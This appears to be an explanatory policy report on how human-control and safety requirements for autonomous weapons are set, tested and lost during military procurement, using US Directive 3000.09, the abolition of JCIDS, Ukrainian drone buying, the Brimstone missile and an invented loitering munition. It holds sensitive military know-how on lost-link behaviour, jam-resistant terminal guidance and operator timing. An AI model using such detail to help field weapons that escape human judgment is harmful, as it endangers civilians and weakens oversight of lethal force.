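# How safety constraints enter autonomous weapons during military procurement

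## How a weapon is bought and where it can be checked

Military procurement is the process by which armed forces decide what equipment they need, pay companies to develop and produce it, and issue it to units. Much of the safety of a weapon that can choose its own targets depends on decisions officials make years before anyone fires it. They write down what the weapon must do, engineers build it to meet those requirements, and testers, lawyers and senior officials judge the result. A demand for reliability, human control or lawful use can be added or dropped at any of these stages.

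### The order of a purchase

A purchase usually starts with a need. Commanders might report that their drones stop working near enemy jammers. Staff officers turn the need into a requirement, the official statement of what the weapon must do, which becomes the standard for designing, buying and testing it. Officials then choose an acquisition pathway, one of several procedures that differ in their documents, tests and approvals, and sign a contract with a supplier. In developmental testing, which takes place while the supplier develops the weapon, testers look for faults and compare the design with its specification. In operational testing, ordinary users operate the weapon in realistic conditions. If the results satisfy the officials in charge, they approve the weapon for fielding, which means issuing it to units for operational use. Software updates continue for as long as the weapon stays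 in service.

In practice, an army may sign one contract for prototypes and others for development and production, testing overlaps with design, and approvals happen more than once.

In the United States, two sets of rules determine who makes the decisions when a weapon is bought. The general acquisition rules apply to all weapons. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, summarizes them. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), adds duties for weapons with autonomous functions. Under the general rules, an official called the milestone decision authority sets a program's decision points and approves its strategy at each one.

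| Stage | Question to settle | Who decides in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Need | What can forces not do now? | Commanders in the field and the military services |
| Requirement | What must the weapon do? | The service that will own it; the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff also assesses requirements for autonomy |
| Pathway | Which procedure applies? | The program manager, with the decision authority's approval |
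| Contract | What does the supplier owe, and at what price? | A government contracting officer |
| Development | Is the design ready for full engineering work? | The milestone decision authority, and for some autonomous weapons three top defense officials beforehand |
| Testing | Does the weapon perform? | The service runs the tests; Defense Department test offices oversee them |
| Approval | May the weapon go into production and use? | The milestone decision authority, and for some autonomous weapons three top officials again |
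| Fielding | Which units receive it, with what training? | The service |
| Updates | Does a change need new tests or a new approval? | The service, together with the test offices |

The central decision in a major purchase is Milestone B, which authorizes full engineering development and formally starts the program. By then, according to an article in *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109*, analysts have turned gaps in capability into requirements for a specific system, and engineers may have built prototypes and drafted preliminary designs. A reviewer who waits for the formal start will therefore find many design choices already made. In the traditional sequence described in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Acquisitions*, Milestone C opens production and deployment, and operations and support follow. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that "procurement"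 has a narrower meaning in US budgets, the buying of finished items, which for something like an aircraft carrier usually begins after Milestone C.

Many weapons follow a different pathway. The department set up six in 2020, and GAO counts four that weapon programs can use. The most expensive programs now take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability, while the middle tier pathway, for rapid prototyping and fielding, has a target of five years. Faster pathways reduce some checks and move others.

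Who makes these decisions is changing. In November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to abolish its central system for developing requirements and told each military department to review its own process within 90 days. Congress then created portfolio acquisition executives, who control plans and budgets for whole groups of programs. In mid-2026 Hegseth ordered a new portfolio manager for unmanned systems, who reports directly to the department's top leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027 and intends to ask Congress to give it acquisition powers (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Anyone judging whether an official took a step properly must first establish who held the authority on that date.

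Timing matters as much as authority, because each stage builds on the one before. A staff officer can correct a draft requirement by editing it. After the contract is signed, the buyer must negotiate the same correction with a supplier, who may charge for it. Once a design exists, engineers must rework it and testers must repeat their trials, and after production somebody has to recall or scrap the finished units. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) describes two expensive failures. The US Army produced nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets that fell short of what soldiers needed, and they are going into storage. The US Navy committed over $3.4 billion to build six frigates before it had completed their basic and functional design, and in November 2025 it announced that it was stopping work on four of them. Neither product is an autonomous weapon, and neither failure concerned human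 control, but a missing safety feature would also become harder to correct at each stage.

Wood and Hamilton (2026) argue in *Winning by the Rules* that software built by machine learning is hard to correct, even though a supplier can replace it without rebuilding hardware. Small changes to the training data can shift a model's behavior in ways that engineers struggle to trace. If a defect surfaces only when the weapon is ready to deploy, fixing it means reworking every version built on top of it.

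GAO's remedy is to let requirements develop alongside working prototypes. In the traditional approach, officials fix cost, schedule and performance early, so weapons, according to GAO, are built to requirements set years in advance. Evolving requirements should reveal faults sooner, but they also create a risk that officials will add a safety limit in one round and drop it in the next. Somebody has to keep track of those changes.

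### Three classes of weapon

The US Defense Department classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target.

An **autonomous weapon system** can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that the Israeli Harpy arguably fits this definition. The Harpy, a drone dating from the early 1990s, detects enemy radar transmitters and destroys them without a person choosing the individual radar.

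An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** is an autonomous weapon whose operator can watch it and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The US company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones this way, with an "operator on the loop" who can step in, although the drone can carry out the whole mission alone.

A **semi-autonomous weapon system** engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the final approach, as long as the operator chooses the target. For example, the Switchblade 600 is a loitering munition, an armed drone that waits over an area and destroys itself in hitting its target. Earlier versions could keep pursuing a target after losing the data link, but an operator had selected that target.

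These classes depend on how a weapon is used as well as on its hardware. The department defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended to only engage" what an operator has selected, without specifying whose intention counts. Anduril's Altius drone could plausibly count as autonomous, but it reportedly operates as a semi-autonomous weapon because, as the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview, the operator must make the final call on each target. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch, when the crew can no longer point to it. The department still classes them as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen targets are within the seeker's view. Just Security concludes that whether a weapon is autonomous depends partly on the choice to let it act.

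Defining weapons this way makes sense because the danger depends on how people use a machine as well as on what it can do. But an inspector cannot determine a weapon's class just by taking it apart, because the requirement, the operating manual and the training course are also evidence. Commanders can also change procedures much faster than engineers can change hardware. Directive 3000.09 addresses this by requiring commanders to get specific approval before they use a semi-autonomous weapon for autonomous attack.

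The boundary is also unclear in one respect. A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and the directive leaves open whether the drones may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The next edition may settle this. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year thereafter. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The deadline passed in early September 2026, and no new edition appears to have been published by early December.

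### An invented example: the munition that loses its link

The following case is invented. An army uses loitering munitions that operators steer by radio. Enemy jamming keeps cutting the link during the last part of the flight, and most of the munitions crash without hitting anything. The army asks for a munition that can finish its attack after it loses the link.

Suppose an operator marks an armored vehicle on a screen and loses the video feed a few seconds later. One supplier's munition keeps tracking the marked vehicle and dives on it, but breaks off the attack if it loses sight of the vehicle behind a building. This munition is semi-autonomous because a person chose the only target it will attack. A rival's munition behaves the same way until the vehicle disappears, then searches the surrounding area for another vehicle of the same type and attacks that one. No operator selected the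 second vehicle, and a type of vehicle is not a specific target group, so the rival's munition is an autonomous weapon.

Both munitions could carry the same camera, processor and recognition software. Both also meet the need as the army phrased it, since "finish its attack" can mean hitting the marked vehicle or hitting something like it.

### Reliable, controllable, lawful

Officials, suppliers and journalists often ask whether a weapon like this is "safe" or "approved". Those words combine three questions that have separate answers: whether the weapon works reliably, whether people can exercise judgment over it, and whether an army could use it lawfully.

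Testing addresses reliability. Testers would want to know how often the munition hits the marked vehicle after the link fails, how often it hits something else, and whether it breaks off when it should. Jamming does not excuse a bad result, because the Defense Department lists it among the causes of failure that designers must allow for. For the department, minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level, not to zero, while the weapon still does its job. An unintended engagement is roughly the use of force against people or things that nobody meant to attack, and somebody has to decide what level of it is acceptable. The service that buys the weapon conducts the tests. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees developmental testing, and the director of operational test and evaluation evaluates the operational performance of the programs that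 office oversees.

The requirement for human judgment comes from policy. The US standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require manual control of each engagement. Even a munition that never missed could fail this standard if the screen didn't show whether it would search for a second vehicle after losing its link, because the operator marking the first vehicle would not know what he or she was authorizing. The standard covers both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, but only some autonomous weapons need approval from top officials, and requests for that approval go to the under secretary for policy. Of the two munitions in the invented case, only the rival's would need this approval.

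A legal review determines whether armed forces could use the weapon lawfully at all. The United States has conducted such reviews as a matter of policy since 1974, according to Wood and Hamilton, and states that have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, must conduct a similar review under its Article 36. US military departments must ensure that the reviews take place, and the Defense Department's general counsel coordinates on the weapons that go to top officials. A lawyer would ask where the army means to use the munition, because searching for a second armored vehicle carries more legal risk on a road full of buses and ambulances than in open desert. A favorable review does not make every later strike lawful, because the commander who launches the munition must still apply the law to the situation at hand.

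The offices that answer these questions depend on one another. Before fielding, the top officials who approve an autonomous weapon must verify that testing under realistic conditions has assessed its performance and that lawyers have completed their review, so policy approval depends on the testers' and lawyers' findings but does not replace them. Wood and Hamilton observe that all three processes draw on the same underlying evidence. Some material belongs mainly to one office, such as the lawyers' reading of a treaty or the training plan that policy officials examine, but all three could use the results of a set of flights with the jammers switched on. Testers would get a hit rate, policy officials would learn whether operators had correctly predicted what the munition would do, and lawyers would learn how it behaved near vehicles it was not supposed to attack. Sharing the record saves time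 and money, but any gap in it affects every office that relies on it. If all the flights took place over an empty range, none of the three offices knows what the munition does in traffic.

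## Turning a battlefield need into a requirement

Armed forces usually ask for autonomy to solve a practical problem. Jammers cut the radio link, more attackers arrive than the defenders can handle, trained operators run short, or each hit costs too much. The wording of the resulting requirement largely determines how much the weapon will do without a person, even though the original complaint may not have mentioned autonomy.

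### Why forces ask for autonomy

CSIS points out that an army can lose a radio link to terrain, distance or the curvature of the Earth as well as to jamming. It may therefore want a munition that can finish its attack without a link, even against an enemy with few jammers.

Mass attacks lead to a different demand. In October 2025 Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones, which fly long distances and explode on arrival, and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles at Ukrainian cities. That is an average of about 170 drones a day. A requirement for a defensive weapon may therefore specify how many targets it must engage in how many minutes. If 20 drones cross a defended zone in five minutes and an operator needs 30 seconds to check each one, one operator can check only ten. The army could add a second operator, buy a display that makes checking faster, or let the weapon fire at targets no operator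 has checked. If the requirement states only the rate of fire, the supplier may pick whichever option is cheapest.

Staffing is the third pressure. According to CSIS, three to six people typically work on a Ukrainian or Russian strike by a single first-person-view drone, a small aircraft steered through an onboard camera. Besides the pilot, somebody watches the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the explosive, and a commander decides whether to attack. CSIS, which favors faster adoption of autonomy, concludes that "software is the only way out". But software could take over the flying and much of the watching and still leave the attack decision to the commander. A requirement to halve the crew should therefore list which jobs to automate.

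Cost per hit works the same way. In a hypothetical example, a $1,000 drone that hits once in five flights costs $5,000 per hit. If a $300 guidance module raises the rate to one in two, each hit costs $2,600. This calculation counts every hit as a success, including a hit on the wrong vehicle. To make it reflect safety, an official has to define a hit as a strike on the target the operator chose and set a separate limit for strikes on anything else.

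### Three responses to a lost link

The hypothetical army's request for a munition that can finish its attack rules out one of the three basic responses to a lost link, which is to abandon the attack.

| After losing the link, the munition… | What a person has decided | Military drawback | Main danger | US class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aborts | Nothing is attacked without a working link | The enemy can stop an attack by jamming | An armed munition comes down in an unplanned place | Semi-autonomous, if operators choose every target |
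| strikes only the target already chosen | This vehicle may be attacked | The munition is wasted if the vehicle hides | The scene changes, or the software slips to a nearby object | Semi-autonomous |
| searches for a new target | This type of target may be attacked, perhaps within a set area and time | Fewer wasted munitions, but less certainty about what they hit | The munition attacks something nobody meant to hit | Autonomous |

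Aborting is the safest option for people near the target, but it doesn't solve the army's original problem. The requirement also has to define "abort", because a munition could climb and wait for the signal to come back, fly to a safe point, or destroy itself in the air.

When the munition continues toward a chosen target after losing its link, the danger grows with the time since the operator last saw the scene. A drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour covers about 28 meters a second. If the link fails 300 meters from the target, the operator's decision is 11 seconds old at impact. If it fails five kilometers out, the decision is three minutes old, which is long enough for an ambulance to stop beside the vehicle or for the crew to climb out and surrender. A requirement can limit how long the operator's choice remains valid. For the hypothetical munition, it might read, "After losing the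 link, attack only the marked vehicle, for no more than 15 seconds, and break off if the vehicle leaves the camera's view."

The last condition covers a case between the second answer and the third. Suppose the vehicle drives behind a building and a similar vehicle comes out on the other side. If the munition is allowed to resume its attack, its software has to determine whether this is the same vehicle. If it mistakes the second vehicle for the first, it has in effect selected a new target. The supplier could still describe the munition as striking only chosen targets.

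A munition that searches for its own target needs limits on place, time and type of target, because no one has picked the individual object. A reported example is Russia's V2U, a loitering munition deployed in February 2025. Just Security writes that it can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets without operator involvement, and that Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous. CSIS writes that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, though Russia has come closest with the V2U. The two accounts are compatible because CSIS means a machine that receives a goal, plans its own route and chooses how to strike, while a weapon can meet the US definition of autonomous with much less.

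Outsiders often can't tell how a weapon responded to losing its data link. A 2021 United Nations report described the use in Libya of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, against supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to the operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted fully autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes that and says an operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes. A munition that strikes without a connection may have pursued a target somebody had already marked, or it may have found its own. A written requirement for what the weapon does when it loses its link, together with a recording of what the operator selected, would give investigators something to check.

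### Ukraine: guidance that survives jamming

Ukraine's most practical answer to jamming has been terminal guidance by machine vision, in which a camera and a small computer steer the last part of the flight. The operator flies the drone close enough to see the target and marks it on the screen. The software then tracks the marked object from frame to frame and steers to keep it in the center of the picture. Because the tracking and steering happen on board, jamming the radio link at this stage does not stop the attack.

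The method has weak points that a requirement should cover. The target grows in the picture as the drone approaches, so the software has to keep updating the stored pattern. Smoke or shadow can hide the target, and the software can start tracking a similar object beside it. Testers therefore need to know from what distance the system must hold its target, in what visibility, and with what other objects nearby.

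A tracker of this kind follows what a person has marked, while automatic target recognition picks out objects in the picture that look like tanks or aircraft. CSIS reports that recognition and navigation aids were routine in Ukraine by mid-2026. Recognition can help an operator notice a target, and it can also give the munition targets that no person has marked. The army has to state in the requirement which use it is buying.

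Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, combined the two functions. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. The quadcopters could then correct their flight after losing the signal, identify and rank targets by computer vision, and detonate on impact. This arrangement suits parked aircraft because the group an operator selects will probably be unchanged when the drone arrives. The same written permission to choose within a selected group would be riskier on a road, where vehicles join and leave the group.

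Ukrainian units can quickly tell developers what they need. Delta, the country's battlefield management software, began in 2016 as a digital map drawn by volunteers for soldiers in the Donbas region, and gained applications one at a time as units asked for them. Brave1, a platform the government launched in 2023, connects weapons developers with the forces, gives them grants and helps arrange trials. The Defense Ministry's procurement agency buys centrally, and in 2025 units also began ordering drones through Brave1's online market with points they had earned for strikes confirmed on video.

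Letting units choose their drones can improve reliability, because a crew whose drones miss can order a different model next time. The effect on restraint is less certain, because units earn points for confirmed strikes and none when a munition correctly breaks off an attack. A unit that compares products by points may therefore prefer one that searches for a second target. A ministry that wants units to prefer the more cautious product has to write limits on the weapon's behavior into the conditions for entering the market.

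The main administrative step before general supply is codification, in which the Defense Ministry registers a model and assigns it a stock number based on technical documents and trials. This check is only as demanding as the specification. If the specification requires the drone to attack after losing its link, a trial can confirm that it does so without anyone asking what else it might attack. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands a month, according to CSIS, and drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. Officials can't examine every model as closely as a peacetime air force examines a missile, so a short clause on the lost-link response, identical for every supplier, would probably achieve more than a long review of a few products.

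### Brimstone: an operator added to a missile that found its own targets

Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) bought the Brimstone missile, which could find armored vehicles by itself, but later needed a weapon that let a person choose the target.

According to CSIS's reference page on Brimstone, work on the missile restarted in 1992, after the Gulf War had shown the value of precise weapons launched from a distance. Planners intended it for use against massed enemy armor. *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon*, a briefing by an RAF squadron leader (Mulholland 2006), lists the requirements: minimum crew workload, autonomous "fire and forget" operation, several kills in each pass, and use in all weather by day and night. Ukraine would later face the same problem of too many targets for the available crews. The briefing also quotes Air Chief Marshal Sir Jock Stirrup's estimate that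 destroying a single Soviet tank would once have taken 21 Jaguar bombers, while one aircraft with Brimstone could destroy a dozen tanks.

The missile receives a target position, the distances at which to start and stop searching, and a distance at which to destroy itself. When it reaches the distance for starting its search, it scans the ground with radar, classifies what it detects and dives on a suitable target. In a column attack, each missile takes a different vehicle so that they do not all hit the first tank. In an area attack, three to 12 missiles divide the ground into separate search areas.

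So the missile selected a vehicle within an area that people had chosen. Under the US definitions, a Brimstone fired at a particular tank column would arguably be semi-autonomous, while the same missile fired into an area where enemy armor might appear would be autonomous. The search limits were a safety constraint included in the design from the start. They protected people outside the search area but did little for anyone inside it whose vehicle looked like enemy armor.

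In trials during 2005, the RAF fired 22 missiles in all attack modes, against stationary and moving targets, and 21 hit. The missile became fully operational that December. But Britain was by then fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan, and FlightGlobal (2008) reported that the radar seeker and fire-and-forget operation had challenged military planners since the missile entered service. A high hit rate against armor on a test range did not help a pilot who needed to strike one vehicle and spare the others around it.

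The RAF used an urgent requirement, a shortened procedure for meeting needs that arise in current operations. CSIS dates the requirement to 2007, but Army Technology dates it to May 2008. On June 23, 2008, the head of the RAF, Air Chief Marshal Sir Glenn Torpy, publicly confirmed the project and its funding. The upgrade added a seeker for laser guidance, in which somebody points a laser at the chosen target and the missile homes in on the reflected light. The upgraded missile could use the laser, the radar or both.

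The stated reasons differ somewhat. Torpy spoke of more capability against the targets the RAF was then facing, and the Ministry of Defence wanted to make existing weapons "more suitable for the environment they're operating in". FlightGlobal added that a "man-in-the-loop" function would reduce targeting errors and collateral damage. The manufacturer's data sheet, MBDA's *Brimstone* (2018), advertises operator control as a way "to meet restrictive rules of engagement", the orders that govern when a force may fire. That explanation fits the circumstances well, but it comes from sales material written a decade after the ministry's 2008 statement, which did not mention the rules.

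The ministry declined to give further details of the upgrade in 2008, and FlightGlobal's report gives no price. The contract in a British government announcement, *New £14 million contract boosts Brimstone missile stocks*, paid for hundreds of dual-mode missiles to replace those fired in Afghanistan and Libya, not for the upgrade.

The original missile was due in service in 2001 but arrived in March 2005, after delays that included work on its guidance software. The RAF deployed the version with the laser in Iraq and Afghanistan in 2009, only about a year after Torpy's announcement. The shortened procedure added a safeguard that the long one had missed, although shortened procedures have a reputation for dropping safeguards. The RAF had not been close to adding the laser by the ordinary route, since Mulholland's list of future improvements in April 2006 included a data link and software for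 urban areas but no laser.

However, the RAF kept the old mode, and MBDA's 2018 sheet still lists fire-and-forget attacks on several targets at once. Keeping it makes sense for an air force that might still face a tank army. The upgrade let crews choose a target but did not require them to do so. That requirement came from orders, which a commander can change between missions. To make the limit permanent, a government would have had to require the supplier to remove or lock the autonomous mode, and would have given up much of what it originally paid for.

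### Who can insist on a safety requirement in the United States

In the United States, the rules on who may add such a demand changed in 2025, when Hegseth ordered the abolition of the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), the central system that had handled many requirements for 22 years. Under JCIDS, a military service described a gap and the capability it wanted, and the Joint Requirements Oversight Council reviewed the document and validated it, which meant formally accepting the need. The council consists of the services' second-ranking officers and is led by the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*.

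The Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) ended the system. (The Defense Department now also uses the name Department of War.) Press reports date the order to August 20, 2025, and the public copy is dated November 7. Under the order, the council must, as far as the law allows, stop validating individual services' requirements, which are now the services' own responsibility. The council instead ranks the military's most important shared problems each year. A new board, co-led by the vice chairman and the deputy secretary, links those problems to funding, including a reserve that starts with the 2027 budget. A second new body runs experiments with industry to find solutions.

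The implementing rules took effect on January 15, 2026. *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)*, slides from MHSRS, a military health research symposium, summarizes them. Services submit requirements they have already approved, and the council can pull any of them for review. The review covers whether equipment works together, whether it duplicates something else, and whether it addresses a ranked problem. The slides contrast the old system's "mandated certifications" with the new system's certifications, which are "delegated to Services".

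For an official who wants a particular lost-link response in a requirement, the possible routes are now these:

| Who | What they can do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| The service buying the weapon | Write the demand into its own requirement | The same service can later remove it |
| The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Declare a joint performance requirement | Must sign a memorandum that cites a legal basis and justifies the need |
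| The new resourcing board | Single out a service's requirement for change or termination | Only by exception |
| A regional or functional combatant command | State tasks, conditions and standards without a service sponsor | For gaps whose operational risk is unacceptable |
| The chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Assess requirements for autonomy under Directive 3000.09 | An assessment is not a veto |

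The main argument for the change is that the old system was too slow. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) states that the system once took 800 days to approve a single requirement document, and that approval often led to nothing because no money followed. Ukrainian forces adapt drones and software in days, so a two-year-old document may describe a jamming problem that no longer exists. Early experiments could also improve safety, because operators who try a prototype may notice gaps in the information on the screen that no one would find in a document. Years of review do not guarantee a suitable requirement. Brimstone took 13 years from restart to service under Britain's own procedures, and it still gave operators no way to pick out the target vehicle.

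One service official raised the central objection in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo* (2025), asking, "Are we moving faster in the right direction?" The new order measures success mainly by how quickly forces receive capabilities that solve pressing problems. It contains no instruction on autonomous weapons, human judgment or safety. It directs the services to remove reviews and certifications of "low" added value, without defining the term, and to give acquisition staff more freedom to trade performance for speed or lower cost. A limit on search time could fall under either instruction. If the requirement lists that limit as one performance figure among many, a program manager under pressure may reasonably treat it as tradable.

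The loss of an outside reader matters most when a service is keen on the weapon. Under JCIDS, officers from other services had to look at the document, although they were mainly concerned with the needs of the joint force and may not have asked about a lost link. Now the Joint Staff returns a document without action unless it qualifies as a joint performance requirement, and it has 15 days and one round of comments for those that do. The chairman still has a duty under Directive 3000.09, and services must share their approved requirements with the chairman's staff, but only after the service has made its decision. The top officials who can refuse approval review only some autonomous weapons, and they do so even later.

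Wood and Hamilton warn that many rules that look unnecessary were written after accidents, some of them deadly. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defense companies during development, so that review happens alongside design. An adviser at the invented supplier could ask on the first day what the munition does when the marked vehicle disappears. But the advisers would have no oversight powers, and companies would decide whether to use their advice, so the service would still have to specify that behavior in the requirement.

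## Specifying what the operator must be able to decide and stop

A military service could require a munition that allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", the central phrase of US policy, but that wording is too vague for an engineer to build from or a tester to fail a weapon against. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who takes the phrase to mean that people must take part in deciding "how, when, where, and why the weapon will be employed". On this reading, a person may study the area, decide to launch, and leave the rest to the machine. Sayler's wording is still abstract, but an engineer can enforce "when" with a clock and "where" with a boundary on a map.

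### From the directive to a specification

The design rules in section 1.2 of the Department of Defense's directive specify part of what the operator must be able to decide and stop. A weapon must complete its engagement within a time and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before it continues. The controls must show the weapon's status and make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the weapon will. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and the relevant staff must be able to audit the technology and its data.

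None of these rules contains a number, so the buyer has to supply the numbers. The table gives illustrative values for the invented munition, assuming a speed of 50 meters a second.

| Function | Closest design rule in the directive | What the service might specify | What a tester might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Finish within the intended time | Break off no later than 15 seconds after the link fails | Cut the link at several distances and time the response |
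| Area limit | Finish within the intended area | Attack nothing more than 300 meters from the point the operator marked | Have the marked vehicle drive out of the circle |
| Target type | None by name, only "operational constraints" | Attack only the listed types of armored vehicle | Present trucks, ambulances and decoys |
| Abort command | Clear procedures for deactivating functions | Obey any abort command that arrives at least two seconds before impact | Send the command three, two and one seconds before impact |
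| Display | Show which actions the weapon will perform | Before the operator confirms, show what the munition will do if the link fails | Freeze the screen and ask ordinary operators what will happen next |
| Record | Auditable technology and data | Store the marked image, the time, the operator's commands and the software version | Have an outsider reconstruct a flight from the record |

Some of these entries are hard to meet. The area limit works only if the munition can determine its own position, and an enemy who jams the radio link will often jam satellite navigation too. If the position estimate could be wrong by 80 meters, the software has to turn the munition back 80 meters before the boundary. That reduces the usable radius from 300 meters to 220 and the area by almost half. A supplier who tests only with satellite navigation working will miss this problem.

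Section 1.2 does not state that an operator must be able to call back every munition in flight. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes a description of the directive as ensuring that weapons "allow for termination", but the time-and-area rule lets the weapon itself end the engagement. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon does, by definition, give its operator the power to stop an engagement, and the department's ethical principles call for the ability to disengage or deactivate AI systems that behave in unintended ways. A service that wants a recall command should ask for one and specify how late it must still work and where the munition goes afterward. If a munition flies at 50 meters a second and the command stops working two seconds before impact, nobody can stop the attack in its last 100 meters.

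It is hard to keep a record of what a weapon did when it destroys itself, because anything stored on board is likely to be lost in the explosion and the munition can't transmit after its link fails. The ground station can still save what the operator saw and marked before then. For the seconds between the link failure and the explosion, investigators would have to rely on footage from another drone or on what testers had learned about the software. If the service considers those seconds important, it has to pay for a second camera or a more robust link.

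### The Senate committee's list

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill has a more explicit list. As Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, it would require weapons to:

- allow human operators to supervise them
- include a way to intervene or terminate
- include fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- give controllers adequate monitoring data
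- keep records of target selection data and logic
- operate in compliance with international law, the rules of engagement and department policy

Senate Bill 4784 failed a procedural vote in July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). The contents list in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) has two relevant headings, section 1647 on acquiring autonomous weapons and section 1653 on human oversight of the use of force.

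The useful additions for a designer are the record and the return to manual control, neither of which section 1.2 of the directive spells out. Liang traces the committee's language to two earlier bills, whose wording shows how much freedom a designer might have.

One of them is U.S. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. Its whole list applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", and supervision, intervention and manual control are also required only "when appropriate given system design". There is a good reason for such conditions. Kelly's text calls for manual control when an enemy jams the weapon, but jamming cuts off manual control of a munition steered by radio. Without an exception, the rule would exclude every such munition unless it had another link, such as a trailing fiber-optic cable. However, the supplier creates the "system design",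 so a company that leaves out the receiver to save money can then argue that supervision in flight is inappropriate for its product. A military service can prevent this by deciding which functions are appropriate before it invites designs.

Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed wrote the other bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which the committee followed more closely. It requires personnel to "consistently monitor" deployed autonomous weapons that use AI, and operators to keep a means of disengaging or deactivating those that behave in unintended or illegal ways. To define "appropriate levels of human judgment" for a weapon, it sets two levels. Level 1 covers weapons that pose little or no risk to human life or safety if they fail to act as designed, and Level 2 covers those that pose moderate to high risk. The levels rank danger, so an engineer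 who learns that the munition is Level 2 still doesn't know what the operator must see, decide or be able to stop.

A small change of wording in the Coons-Reed bill could matter more. Under the directive, a weapon must be designed to finish an engagement within its limits, and must also stop or ask the operator if it fails to. The bill joins these two conditions with "or", so it would not clearly require a weapon designed to stay within its limits to have a fallback if that design fails. The senators may not have intended this, but a supplier's lawyer could read it that way. A service can avoid the ambiguity by writing both conditions into its own requirement.

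### Twelve seconds for ten munitions

Even a weapon with every function on the list can leave the operator too little time to use them. Suppose a version of the munition finds possible targets itself and the operator must approve each one. If it recognizes a target at 600 meters and flies at 50 meters a second, the operator has 12 seconds before impact. An operator handling ten munitions that arrive together has 1.2 seconds for each.

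If the video arrives half a second late and the munition can't obey a command in the last two seconds, 9.5 of the 12 seconds are left, or 0.95 seconds for each of the ten targets. An operator may manage to press a button ten times in that period, but can hardly check whether a vehicle is an ambulance, look at who is standing next to it and compare it with the orders.

The basic calculation fits on one line:

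seconds per target = operators × recognition distance ÷ (speed × number of munitions)

A buyer can use it in reverse. Suppose trials show that a trained operator needs six seconds to check one target properly. (This figure is an assumption; a real program would have to measure it with ordinary users who are tired and under pressure.) Ten targets then need 60 seconds of attention. Leaving the delays aside, the service has several ways to find them:

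| Change | What it would take |
|---|---|
| More operators | Five people, each handling two munitions |
| Earlier recognition | A camera and software that work at 3,000 meters instead of 600 |
| Fewer munitions at once | Two for each operator |
| Staggered arrival | One munition every six seconds |
| Slower flight | 10 meters a second, too slow for many winged drones to stay in the air |

Each option costs money or gives up some of the surprise and mass that made the army want ten munitions, so the number belongs in the requirement. If the document requires only "human approval of each target", a supplier can comply by adding an approval button, and the army may not discover the staffing problem until combat.

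The specification must also define what the munition does if the operator doesn't answer. If it breaks off without approval, the operator controls each attack, but one who needs six seconds per target can approve only two munitions, and the other eight are wasted. If it attacks unless the operator objects, all ten can strike, but the operator can only veto attacks, not approve them. The weapon then counts as autonomous, and as operator-supervised only if the operator can veto an attack in time. Commanders who have watched eight munitions crash will want to change this setting. It may be a single line of software, so the requirement should specify who is allowed to change it.

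Even with more time, operators may trust a wrong identification that they could have questioned. This danger is associated with the shootdowns of friendly aircraft by US Patriot batteries in 2003. The display should therefore show the evidence for a proposed target, such as the image itself, as well as the software's label.

The same problem can arise earlier, in the command software that decides which targets reach the operator's screen. CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover any software that can select and engage targets once activated, including software that directs other weapons. Under the current definition, the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon need only keep control over target selection, and an operator who confirms a list of ten targets with one keystroke has arguably done so. Whether the operator exercised any judgment depends on how long the list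 was on the screen and what it showed, both of which a tester can measure.

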